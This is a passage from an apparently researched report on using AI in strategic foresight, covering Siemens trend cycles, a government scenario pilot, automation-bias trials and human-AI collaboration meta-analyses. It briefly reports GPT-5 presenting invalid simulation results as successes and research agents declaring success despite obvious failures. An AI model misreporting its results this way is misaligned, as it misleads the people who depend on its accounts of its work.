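The study covers only two cycles in one organisation, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to AI, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated its effect. The team had two more years of practice by 2025, and the business questions had probably changed too. One of the researchers works for Siemens Professional Education. Still, logs of effort from the same process are better evidence than most claims about saved time, which rest on memory or guesswork.

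### Five tensions

Participants kept describing trade-offs, which Rohrbeck and colleagues sorted into five tensions.

- Speed and legitimacy. Staff didn't accept AI output as a basis for decisions until experts had debated it. One participant saw no value in speed if colleagues distrusted the result or felt left out.
- Breadth and focus. AI made it less likely that the team would forget something important, but a longer list was harder to narrow down, because more of it seemed relevant.
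- Standardisation and context. The trend profiles became more consistent with one another. They also showed little knowledge of Siemens, so people had to work out what each trend meant for the company.
- Structured ideation and radical novelty. AI helped the team see a topic from other angles, but mostly by recombining what people already knew.
- Augmentation and accountability. A model can propose and draft, but it can't take responsibility for a decision.

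Better models would probably ease some of these tensions more than others. A model with access to Siemens's internal documents could write profiles that fit the company better, if confidentiality rules allow it. But no improvement would make a model accountable. Rohrbeck and colleagues argue that the division of work between people and AI depends on an organisation's need for legitimacy and responsibility, as well as on what the models can do. This need also limits how short the cycle can become, because experts take as long to debate a draft written in an hour as one written in a month.

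### A government pilot

*Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* (Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Public Administration Review*, reports larger savings from a government pilot that used language models to develop scenarios. Staff hours fell by 60–70% across preparation, data collection, analysis and synthesis, according to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from Queensland University of Technology. Costs fell by about 60%, partly because the project relied less on outside consultants. The team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

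QUT gives percentages but no hours. It doesn't say whether staff logged or estimated their time, or whether the baseline was an earlier project or what such projects usually need. The "traditional four" scenarios are a general norm, so the baseline for hours may also be a norm. The 60–70% time saving is therefore weaker evidence than the Siemens figures, although they are similar. Siemens cut drafting time per profile by 64% and routine work in two phases by about half.

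In the pilot, the saving on one task was also much larger than the saving on the whole project. Software that removed duplicates by comparing meanings cut the manual work of extracting information by 95.2%, making that task about 21 times faster. Overall, the staff needed 60–70% fewer hours, a speed-up of 2.5 to 3.3 times. Extraction alone could account for this overall saving only if it had previously taken 63–74% of all the hours.

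QUT also reports that the team analysed thousands of pages of policy documents in weeks instead of months. This saving applies only to the document analysis. QUT says traditional scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months, but does not say how long the whole pilot took.

### Six months in six hours

Individual researchers have claimed much larger time savings. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies from scientists, several of whom work for OpenAI, the model's developer. Contributor Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimates that GPT-5 reduced six person-months of work to six person-hours, a factor of 1,000.

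Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so doing it in six hours is about 170 times faster. Counting nights and weekends, six months is about 4,380 hours and the factor is 730, which is still below 1,000. Spears also estimates that the work would otherwise have taken a month or two with two postdocs. If he had worked full time alongside them, that would have been three to six person-months, so six months is the top of his range.

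Spears wanted to know how fuel density should rise from the hot centre of a fusion capsule to its cold outer layer for burning to spread most easily. GPT-5 helped him formulate the equations and wrote a simulation in minutes, which he thinks would have taken him a few working days. He then spent a few hours adjusting the starting conditions, because GPT-5's choices gave empty or invalid results that it presented as successes. He also had GPT-5 work out a theoretical explanation, partly to check the simulation's results. He warns that anyone using the model this way needs to be a confident physicist who can tell when it is wrong.

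This workflow was for research rather than planning. One expert worked on a question he had chosen, could judge the answer himself and needed nobody's approval. A ministry that used GPT-5 as skillfully as Spears did would still have to wait for its panel. The result was also only a start on the real problem, because it was a simplified model in which the fuel doesn't move.

Case studies like this are mostly about successes. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents try to take four machine learning ideas from proposal to finished paper with little human help. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. One recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures, much as GPT-5 did with Spears's simulations.

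A fair estimate of the speed-up has to include time spent on failed attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds and failures take as long as successes, each six-hour success takes 24 hours on average, and a speed-up of 170 times drops to about 43. That success rate doesn't apply to Spears, who steered the model throughout, because Trehan and Chopra used 2025 models and mostly let their agents work alone. But a planner who bases a schedule on one successful run will usually allow too little time.

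Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, a newsletter post by the developer of an AI agent for scenario planning, claims that the agent completed a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 minutes. The post includes no test of this claim, and the developer admits that the early results are not as good as an experienced facilitator's. Even if the claim is right, the agent saves days rather than months, and would shorten the planning cycle by about a week if the analysis would have taken five working days.

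An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory is closer to planning. On 1 May 2025, 14 teams of researchers spent a day on problems in nuclear energy with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes how one team of four planned an AI system for simulating and controlling fusion reactors. They gave ChatGPT their brainstorming notes and areas of expertise, and it split the project into tasks and suggested who should do them. Each member worked on a part for two to three hours, and within a few hours the team had a concept paper with objectives, tasks and measures of success. Other teams produced research roadmaps, and one got a complete experimental programme with a budget.

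A first draft of a research plan can be ready in hours, but it isn't clear how much of that speed was due to AI, because no team did the same job without it. The laboratory had also brought all the experts together on the same day, which planners usually spend weeks arranging, and the team of four credited its mix of expertise and a well-defined template as well. The drafts needed a lot of checking. ChatGPT invented the citations in one team's white paper and suggested pumping cooling fluid at 50,000 metres per second. A team working on corrosion found that the models had missed the best recent studies, some of them behind paywalls.

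### Why fast tasks leave slow plans

The effect of a fast tool on a whole process depends on how much of the process it speeds up. If p is that share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the tool makes it,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save overall, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose an energy ministry takes 26 weeks to make a plan, and scanning, analysis and drafting account for 40% of that time. If AI makes these tasks 50 times faster, they shrink from more than ten weeks to about one working day. The other 15.6 weeks don't change, so the plan still takes about 16 weeks, and the whole process is about 1.6 times as fast.

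The table shows how many weeks remain out of 26 for different values of p and s.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| 40% | 19.1 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| 70% | 13.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 10.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A factor of 50 is plausible for a single task. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro a mathematics paper, and in less than 18 minutes it improved the main result, which he thinks would have taken most experts a few days. The paper's authors had already found a better improvement, but he checked that the model hadn't looked it up. Three eight-hour days would be about 80 times as long. But once AI is that fast, an even faster model hardly helps. At a share of 40%, going from 50 times faster to instant saves the ministry one more day.

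AI would have to speed up nearly every task to cut planning from months to hours. Turning 1,040 working hours into 8 requires a total speed-up of 130. Even if the accelerated tasks took no time, they would have to make up more than 99% of the original work. Making every task 50 times faster, including the meetings, would still leave almost 21 hours. A single two-day workshop would exceed the 8-hour target. The 84% saving claimed for RoadMapper applies to designing a roadmap, so it gives some indication of the speed-up (s) for one task but little indication of how long a planning cycle would take.

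The savings measured or estimated in ordinary use are much smaller than that. If early research takes up a third of the ministry's 26 weeks, the 10–15% speed-up that the World Economic Forum estimated would save about a week.

Even these figures can be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tasks are done one after another. If the ministry's analysts do the scan while they wait for replies to a Delphi survey, a faster scan saves labour but no calendar time. The formula also leaves out new work that AI creates, such as checking claims against their sources. Checking 16 long AI-written reports at over five hours each would take one person more than two weeks, though several people could share the work.

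To get well below 16 weeks, the ministry would have to change the part of the process that AI doesn't speed up. It could send specialists a draft in the first week and collect their comments while the analysts check the evidence. It could give departments two weeks to respond instead of six, or ask them all for approval at once instead of one after another. The ministry could have done most of this without AI, but an early draft makes it easier because people have something to respond to. Dropping the consultation would save the most time, but it would give others much less reason to accept the plan.

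### More material to choose from

If the cycle stays the same length, planners can use the saved hours to review more material. Siemens read 16 reports in 2025, up from three in 2023, and got 14 more trends from them, an increase of 19%. The modest increase suggests that the reports overlapped a lot. A trend also needed two independent sources to get on the long list, which is easier with 16 reports than with three. If the same rule applied in 2023, some of the additional trends may have been in the 2023 reports too, but with only one source.

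Nobody yet knows whether the 2025 cycle led to better decisions, and the increase from four initiatives to eight is not enough to tell. Eight is better if the old process had overlooked four good initiatives, but if the budget was the same, each may have received half as much money.

The eight scenarios in the government pilot raise the same problem. More scenarios make it harder to overlook a plausible future, but someone has to compare the options in each. With 100 candidates, going from four scenarios to eight increases the number of judgements from 400 to 800. A model could make them quickly, but tests have found that the accuracy of model judgement is limited.

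Planners may gain more by spending the saved hours judging candidates than adding to the list. In the 147 hours that Siemens might have saved on drafting, an analyst could hold more than 70 two-hour conversations with specialists, including people whose failed experiments were never reported.

### More frequent updates

Cheaper analysis also lets planners revise a plan more often. According to *Understanding the future*, a paper on designing foresight software, fewer organisations are using strategic foresight because it is too slow and expensive for routine use, although managers need to make decisions faster and revise them more often. If a ministry revises its plan every three years, the evidence behind it is on average at least 18 months old. In a field like batteries, where costs change quickly, a priority can become obsolete in that time.

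Siemens has also tried continuous monitoring of software engineering trends. According to *Case study TriSE* by fortiss, a German research institute, Siemens' manual reviews of trends were too slow and too limited, so fortiss built a partly automated platform. The platform continuously collects scientific publications and data from developer sites and uses machine learning to identify emerging trends. This is fortiss' own account, and it does not include a measurement of how much earlier Siemens now learns about a trend or whether it acts on the information sooner.

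The plan doesn't need to change more often just because the evidence is updated more often. Laboratories can't hire and dismiss battery chemists every month, and model scores vary from run to run, so a monthly ranking would move projects in and out of the top ten for no good reason. Scenario planners already deal with this by watching for signposts, which are observable signs that one scenario is becoming more likely. The developer of Deep Future wants to automate this method. For the ministry, a signpost might be the first grid-scale sodium-ion order without a subsidy. AI could check for signposts every day, and the ministry would reopen the plan only when one appeared.

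That requires reliable detection. If the ministry has 20 signposts and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it will average one false alarm a month. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Requiring a second, independent source before raising an alarm, as Siemens did for its long list, would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

### Access for smaller organisations

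QUT argues that generative AI makes good foresight possible for small organisations. This is plausible, since a town council or a small company may have no foresight staff and no money for consultants. Without AI, such an organisation often wouldn't do a foresight exercise.

Lack of money is only one obstacle to foresight, though. *Development of a hybrid scenario process to support strategic foresight of companies* (2025) describes a process combining AI and human work that Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, developed for a company. The company had few people and little money for foresight, complicated decision procedures, and little experience with AI tools. AI can do some of the work of missing staff, but it can't simplify the company's decision procedures, and using it well requires skills the company lacked.

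Small organisations also find it harder to check the output. Siemens had 57 experts to challenge what the models suggested and could pay for more outside advice. A council with one analyst would get a report of similar length and polish, but might have nobody who could spot an error such as a cooling fluid moving at 50,000 metres per second. Sharing specialists with neighbouring councils or using a public body's library of checked trends might help more than a better model.

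### The case for cheap forecasts and scenarios

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools. They would provide analysis that almost anyone could use at any time, which goes beyond speeding up existing exercises.

The first is a forecasting service that takes questions in ordinary language, such as how good British AI will be in two years. It turns each question into several precise ones, estimates the probability of each answer from similar past events and current information, and explains how the precise questions differ from what the user may have meant. This explanation matters for planning because the system would have to replace a question such as whether sodium-ion research deserves public money with questions about, say, production costs and sales in 2030. Someone should check whether those are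 the right questions before reading the probabilities.

The second tool automates scenario planning. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and models play the main actors while another model, the "game master", determines what happens. The system repeats this hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and where small changes made a big difference. The third tool would do open-source intelligence, which means using public information to work out what governments and companies are doing. The ministry could use it to investigate why a battery maker announced a breakthrough the week before a funding round.

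Forethought's best argument is that most decisions now get no formal forecast or scenarios, just someone's intuition and perhaps a newspaper column. A system that is mediocre by the standards of skilled forecasters could still be an improvement. For these decisions, the claim that AI turns months into hours may even understate the benefit, since they would otherwise have had no workshop at all. Forethought also expects that if many people had access to similar analyses, it would be harder to exploit others' ignorance.

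The argument works better for forecasts than for scenarios. Developers can check forecasts against events, so they can score a system on thousands of questions and improve it. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters, but warns that the systems' probabilities are not consistently reliable and that past events help least with some of the most important questions. Developers can't check a scenario about 2030 until then, but they could test the system on historical situations. For these tests, Forethought proposes using models trained only on texts from before a certain date.

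The number of simulations can also mislead. If sodium-ion batteries win in 70% of 500 runs, that figure measures how often the game master let them win, not how likely they are to win in reality. A game master biased towards new technology would bring that bias to all 500 runs. Forethought acknowledges that such biases would contaminate everything that follows, but still values the scenarios as a way to stretch people's thinking, which doesn't require accurate percentages. A planner could therefore use the scenarios with the percentages hidden.

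Forethought also worries that people will trust the tools too much and that schemers will use them to plan harmful actions. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, those who can pay for the most computing power will get the best forecasts. The town council would then forecast better than it does today, but it could fall further behind the companies it negotiates with.

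## What human reviewers decide, catch and miss

A ministry or town council that uses AI forecasts and scenarios still needs people to notice when they are wrong. Whether reviewers catch errors depends on which steps they check, what they know about the subject, how much time they have, and whether they saw the model's answer before forming their own.

### Where a person can act

People can intervene at seven points in making a plan. The failures in the table could all happen to the energy ministry's battery plan.

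| Point | What the person must know | Evidence they need | What a failed check looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Which decision the plan will feed into | The decision-maker's own account of the choice | The model compares battery types, but the ministry has to decide about factories |
| Choosing sources | Who works on the subject and where they publish | A list of the sources searched and of known sources left out | The scan covers English-language journals, and nobody asks about Korean manufacturers |
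| Adding candidates | What people have tried, including what failed | The full list and a sample of what the model dropped | Specialists reword the model's entries and add none of their own |
| Checking claims | Enough of the subject to tell whether a passage supports a claim | The passage itself, with its test conditions | A reviewer opens a link, sees a page on the right topic and moves on |
| Ranking | What success would be worth, and which weaknesses rule a candidate out | Scores, reasons, and how much both change between runs | A panel swaps ninth and tenth place and leaves the rest |
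| Approving | What the earlier checks covered | A record of who checked what, with open objections | A director signs because four colleagues already have |
| Stopping | What would make the plan not worth finishing | Conditions agreed in advance, and results to compare with them | Everyone doubts the draft, but the minister has announced a publication date |

Most of these failures leave the same tick or signature as a successful check. The checks also need different reviewers. A battery chemist can tell whether a passage supports a claim about an electrode, but may not know what else the ministry could buy with the money.

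Stopping a plan gets harder as it advances, because more people have announced it, paid for it or put their names to it. South Africa's communications minister withdrew his department's AI policy only after the government had published it and journalists had checked its references.

### A question about partners

Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, work through a small planning decision about whether a research team should answer a funding agency's call for proposals. They asked Perplexity, a search tool that draws on several language models, for yes/no questions the team should consider. It produced 20 sensible questions about eligibility, budget, staff and risks.

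One of Perplexity's 20 questions was whether the team had identified potential partners. A team could truthfully say yes after picking some names from a website. An expert would also ask whether the team has an established relationship with them, because working with strangers is riskier. Kovalerchuk and Fegley's own list for a similar decision has 13 questions, seven of which concern the team's history with the customer and with the official who would monitor the project. None of Perplexity's questions covers that history.

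Perplexity also proposed going ahead with a project if at least six of seven summary questions got a yes. In the researchers' worked example, an expert judges four combinations of answers and contradicts this rule on three of them. The expert treats being original and aligned with the call as a requirement, and so rejects a project that meets the other six conditions, but accepts another with only four yeses.

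The researchers call their remedy causal prompt engineering. The expert judges a few combinations of answers to yes/no questions about a project, and the method infers the rest of the expert's decision rule. The method assumes that improving one answer never makes a project less acceptable, so if the expert rejects a combination, every worse one fails too. Seven questions give 128 combinations, and the expert's four judgements settled 83 of them. An expert could therefore set the rule for a ranking instead of approving hundreds of scores.

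This is a demonstration by the method's developers, and nobody tested whether teams that used the expert's questions made better decisions. A current model might well generate a question about past relationships if prompted, but it couldn't supply the answer, because usually nobody has written down whether a team would work with a partner again.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the tool gave no warning. Anchoring is a related tendency for people's judgements to shift towards the first number or draft they see. Specialists given a draft with 12 priorities will probably edit those 12, even if few of the specialists would have started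 from that list.

A common explanation for what reviewers miss is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental load.

The best recent experiments involve doctors, because researchers can write medical cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

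Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given unaltered ones scored 85%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, the planted errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares flawed advice with unaltered advice but doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

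In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

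When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been quicker to see support in the source. The result still matters to a ministry that links every claim to a passage. The links make errors easier to find, but a reviewer who sees a passage that seems to fit may stop asking whether the claim is true.

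People also reject good advice. Physicians who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer only 64% of the time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found a weaker tendency to follow wrong advice. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgement for correct advice 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

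*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output.

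This can't be the whole explanation, because the physician studies gave medical questions to trained doctors, although no patient depended on the answers. Planners know their subject and care about the result, but they may not see the consequences of a wrong approval for years, which weakens their incentive to check.

### Consultants with GPT-4

For the 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. About half of the consultants developed ideas for new products. Among them, those who used GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work than those without AI.

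The other half analysed a business problem that the researchers had selected because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 wrote more coherent answers in less time than those without it, but were wrong more often. A supervisor who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate groups. Among consultants with GPT-4, 60% of those given an introduction to prompting answered correctly, compared with 71% of those who weren't. That gap could be due to chance, but the introduction evidently didn't improve accuracy.

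In *centaurs and cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, one of the researchers explains that they chose a problem on which GPT-4 would give a wrong but convincing answer, and admits that such a problem was hard to find. Current models might well solve it, but they fail on other problems, and the experiment suggests that even skilled professionals can't easily tell which ones.

### When the pair loses to one of its members

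An experiment can show that AI helps people without showing that the people add anything to the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined both comparisons in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured each difference as

g = (average score of human and AI together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

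with a small correction for small samples. A positive g means that the combination did better. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents repeated the exercise for generative AI and will keep updating it.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly older kinds of AI | 420 papers, generative AI only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
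| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI improved people's work on average, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The analyses share few studies, which makes this pattern more credible. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis include a score for AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss relative to the better of the two (−0.35) than for the gain over people alone (+0.53).

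The 2024 analysis also found that people and AI together beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it.

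For the ministry, this is a reason not to have a person approve every output regardless of the task. A chemist may improve a model's account of electrode research, but a generalist who overrules the model may make the account worse. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, as at Siemens. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

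The comparison with the better of the two is also a stricter test than any the ministry faces, because researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores. A ministry ranking research programmes won't have such scores for years, so it can't know whether to leave the ranking to its specialists or to the model.

A reviewer who learned from the same material as the model also adds less. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may rest on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If an influential article wrongly reports that sodium-ion cells wear out quickly and the model repeats the claim, a specialist who has read the article will probably agree.

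### Too much to read

As an illustration, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 600 candidates needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If the reviewer has only one eight-hour day, each candidate gets 48 seconds.

Suppose a draft plan contains 400 factual claims, 3% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer would catch about seven of the 12 errors and miss about five. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the five to about two, but only if the two reviewers' misses were independent. They probably aren't, because a real source that almost supports a claim can mislead both reviewers.

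Reviewing a mostly correct document also teaches people to trust it. At an error rate of 3%, a reviewer reads about 32 correct claims for every wrong one, and a spot check of 30 claims finds no errors 40% of the time. Many reviewers would reasonably conclude that the model is reliable and start to skim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

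The 2026 meta-analysis is a real example of this problem. Its AI agents screened 15,495 records, kept 2,403 for a full reading and included 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. If the agents had wrongly rejected 1% of the roughly 13,000 records they discarded at screening, about 130 eligible papers would be missing. A random check of 30 discarded records would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. The researchers also had an agent from a different model family audit the work, but they acknowledge that different families may make similar errors.

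The ministry could reduce the load by checking only the claims its decision depends on. If each of ten recommended projects depends on four important claims, reviewers have 40 claims to check instead of 400, which takes less than seven hours at ten minutes each. That would leave the rejected candidates unexamined, so reviewers should also read a random sample of those.

### Ways to organise the review

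Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the model's. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. For the battery plan, each specialist might spend an hour listing candidates and reasons before opening the model's list.

Answering before the AI doesn't fully protect reviewers, since the dermatologists and pathologists all did so and some still gave up correct answers. The order may also matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

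Having specialists write their answers before they see the model's also creates a record. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 corrections and 23 changes for the worse only because they had the physicians' original answers. A ministry that keeps its specialists' original lists can later see what changed because of the model and whether the changes were improvements.

In review by exception, people examine only the items that a system marks as doubtful. The nearest test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. As in the Pakistani trial, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that averaged the assessments of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than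 physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The physicians could also still examine every case, whereas in a review by exception nobody would look at the ones marked green. Suppose the warnings flag 80% of the 12 wrong claims in the illustrative plan, and reviewers, who now have more time per claim, recognise 90% of those. About three errors remain, fewer than the five left by reading everything quickly. If the warnings flag only half of the wrong claims, more than six errors remain, and reading the flagged claims more carefully can't reduce that below six.

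A ministry could also pay critics to find faults, for instance with a fee for each serious error, because ordinary reviewers usually gain nothing by delaying a plan. No trial like those with physicians seems to have tested paid critics.

The ministry could test its own critics by planting errors in the draft and removing all of them after the review. If the critics find 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find seven real errors, the draft probably contained about 12 real errors, of which about five remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

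Logging every human intervention would be useful in any of these designs. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that spent about two weeks studying a copper–zinc catalyst. The agents made 13,679 tool calls (actions such as starting a calculation), and people intervened 16 times. Nine interventions were approvals or decisions that the system had referred to people, four corrected methods, two changed the goal and one set the task. People couldn't edit files directly or steer the agents without leaving a record, so a reader can trace which decisions people made.

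An AI auditor, rather than a person, caught the most important error that the developers report. The draft's central claim was that formate, a molecule on the catalyst's surface, had opposite effects on two copper surfaces because of their geometry. The auditor noticed that the surfaces also carried different amounts of formate, and new calculations with matched amounts overturned the claim. This evidence comes from the developers' own account of a single run, and a log of interventions doesn't show where people should have intervened but didn't. The log can still reveal careless approval, such as a manager releasing 200 candidates in an afternoon without changing any.

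### Whether junior staff can learn to judge

Each of these designs needs people who can judge a claim or a candidate without the model. Today's senior planners learned this partly by scanning literature and drafting profiles, the work AI takes over first.

Experience seems to partly protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, and the experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build the radiologists' trust, so the figures don't predict what happens in a clinic.

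If people gain that protection by doing the work themselves, junior staff who always start from an AI draft may never acquire it. Some evidence supports this. According to One Useful Thing, Dell'Acqua found in a separate experiment that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

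More encouragingly, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured help from a model can immediately improve diagnostic performance, but warns that trainees may trust the model too much and form fewer hypotheses of their own. In Gong and colleagues' study, junior researchers predicted journal tiers about as well as editors, so at least some kinds of judgement don't take decades to learn. The experienced radiologists got more than half their ratings wrong when the suggestions were wrong, so traditional training is not enough protection either.

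The comparison of junior and senior radiologists can't show which part of their experience helps. Drafting a hundred trend profiles may teach a planner to recognise weak evidence, or it may mostly teach formatting. If it mostly teaches formatting, junior staff would learn more by spending the saved hours interviewing people whose experiments failed.

In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, most physicians didn't fear losing their autonomy, but deskilling still came up as a risk. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't cover learning or skill retention, since most experiments measure performance while people still have the AI.

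No study seems to have followed junior planners for several years, but a ministry could monitor its own. It could have them do one scan in five without AI, and have senior colleagues mark those scans without knowing who wrote them. If the unaided scans got worse each year while the AI-assisted ones stayed good, the junior planners would be losing the skills they will later need as reviewers, and the ministry could not tell this from its finished plans.

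## Legitimacy and accountability of AI-assisted plans

Readers also can't tell from a finished plan who agreed to it, or on what terms. One ministry could publish ten battery priorities after six months of argument with laboratories, manufacturers and the finance ministry, and another could publish the same ten after a weekend of work with a language model. Only the first ministry would know whether anyone intends to carry out the plan.

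### What deliberation produces besides a document

A laboratory director who has argued about a priority knows why it is in the plan and has told colleagues that she will work on it, even if she lost the argument. Directors can keep this commitment when a model writes the options, as long as the people who must carry out the plan can still change them. A director who may only comment on a finished list has much less reason to feel bound by it. Siemens staff likewise wanted experts to debate AI output before they relied on it.

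Plans also create winners and losers, so making one involves bargaining. Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) discusses two White House documents that could change which scientists, research groups and projects the government funds. Suppose a transport ministry will support sodium-ion research only if the energy ministry keeps paying for a car-battery testing line. A model could suggest that trade, but only the two ministries can commit to it. Bargaining therefore continues when a model writes the options, but whoever writes the prompt gains influence over which trades people consider.

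Specialists share some of their knowledge only when someone proposes something they know won't work. A model's draft can prompt these objections as well as a colleague's can, and perhaps better, because criticizing it doesn't offend a colleague. The specialists still have to be present and believe that their objections could change the plan.

A model can write a persuasive minority opinion on any plan in seconds, but this is a poor substitute for an objection signed by an expert. An electrochemist who signs an objection to a ministry's plan stakes her reputation on it, and the ministry can call her back in three years if the cells it relies on fail as she predicted. If the plan only has an unsigned list of risks at the end of an AI draft, the ministry has no one to call back.

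### Can AI do strategy?

Business strategy researchers disagree about how much of this is essential. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026, *Strategy Science*) collects seven short essays that grew out of an August 2025 conference panel. The essays mostly discuss companies, but their definitions of strategy also apply to research plans.

Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan treats strategy as a computation in which an organisation represents its problem, searches for possible actions and combines different people's judgements. He argues that AI loosens the human limits on all three. Chess programs, for example, became superhuman by combining a rough judgement of each position with a search through billions of positions. Csaszar imagines a system in which one model proposes a plan, another criticises it, and others simulate competitors and customers. In a 2024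 study by Csaszar and colleagues, experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator.

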